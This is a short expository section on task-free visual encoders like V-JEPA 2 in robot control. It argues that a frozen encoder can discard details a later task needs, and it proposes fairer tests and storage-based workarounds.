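### When the task comes too late

The best argument for learning without a task is that a model can then take on new goals with little extra work. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, a robot arm could start a new job after being given one or a few pictures, with no new training. More recent systems use the same family of encoders. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains larger action models on recordings from several kinds of robot. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes a robot controller whose only visual input is features from a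 later version, V-JEPA 2.1.

This efficiency has a drawback if the encoder drops a detail that a later task needs. If it gives a red lamp and a green lamp the same code, no network that takes only the code as input can distinguish them, however many rewards it is trained on. Pendharkar suggests that adding a small network trained on a few rewards to a frozen encoder may prevent the problem. That can work if the code still contains the detail in a form that is hard to read. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the encoder or give the robot another view of the scene.

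Researchers have mostly tested task-free models on cups, boxes and other things that people often film and handle, so the models' successes are weak evidence of how often they lose a detail that a later task needs. In a fairer test, researchers would wait until the encoder had finished learning to choose which detail the task depends on, and they would include details that are small, random or beyond the robot's control.

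Designers with enough storage can put off choosing which details to discard by keeping the original recordings and retraining once they know the task. An agent with little memory can't do this. If it keeps only a compressed code of what it saw, it loses details before its task is known.
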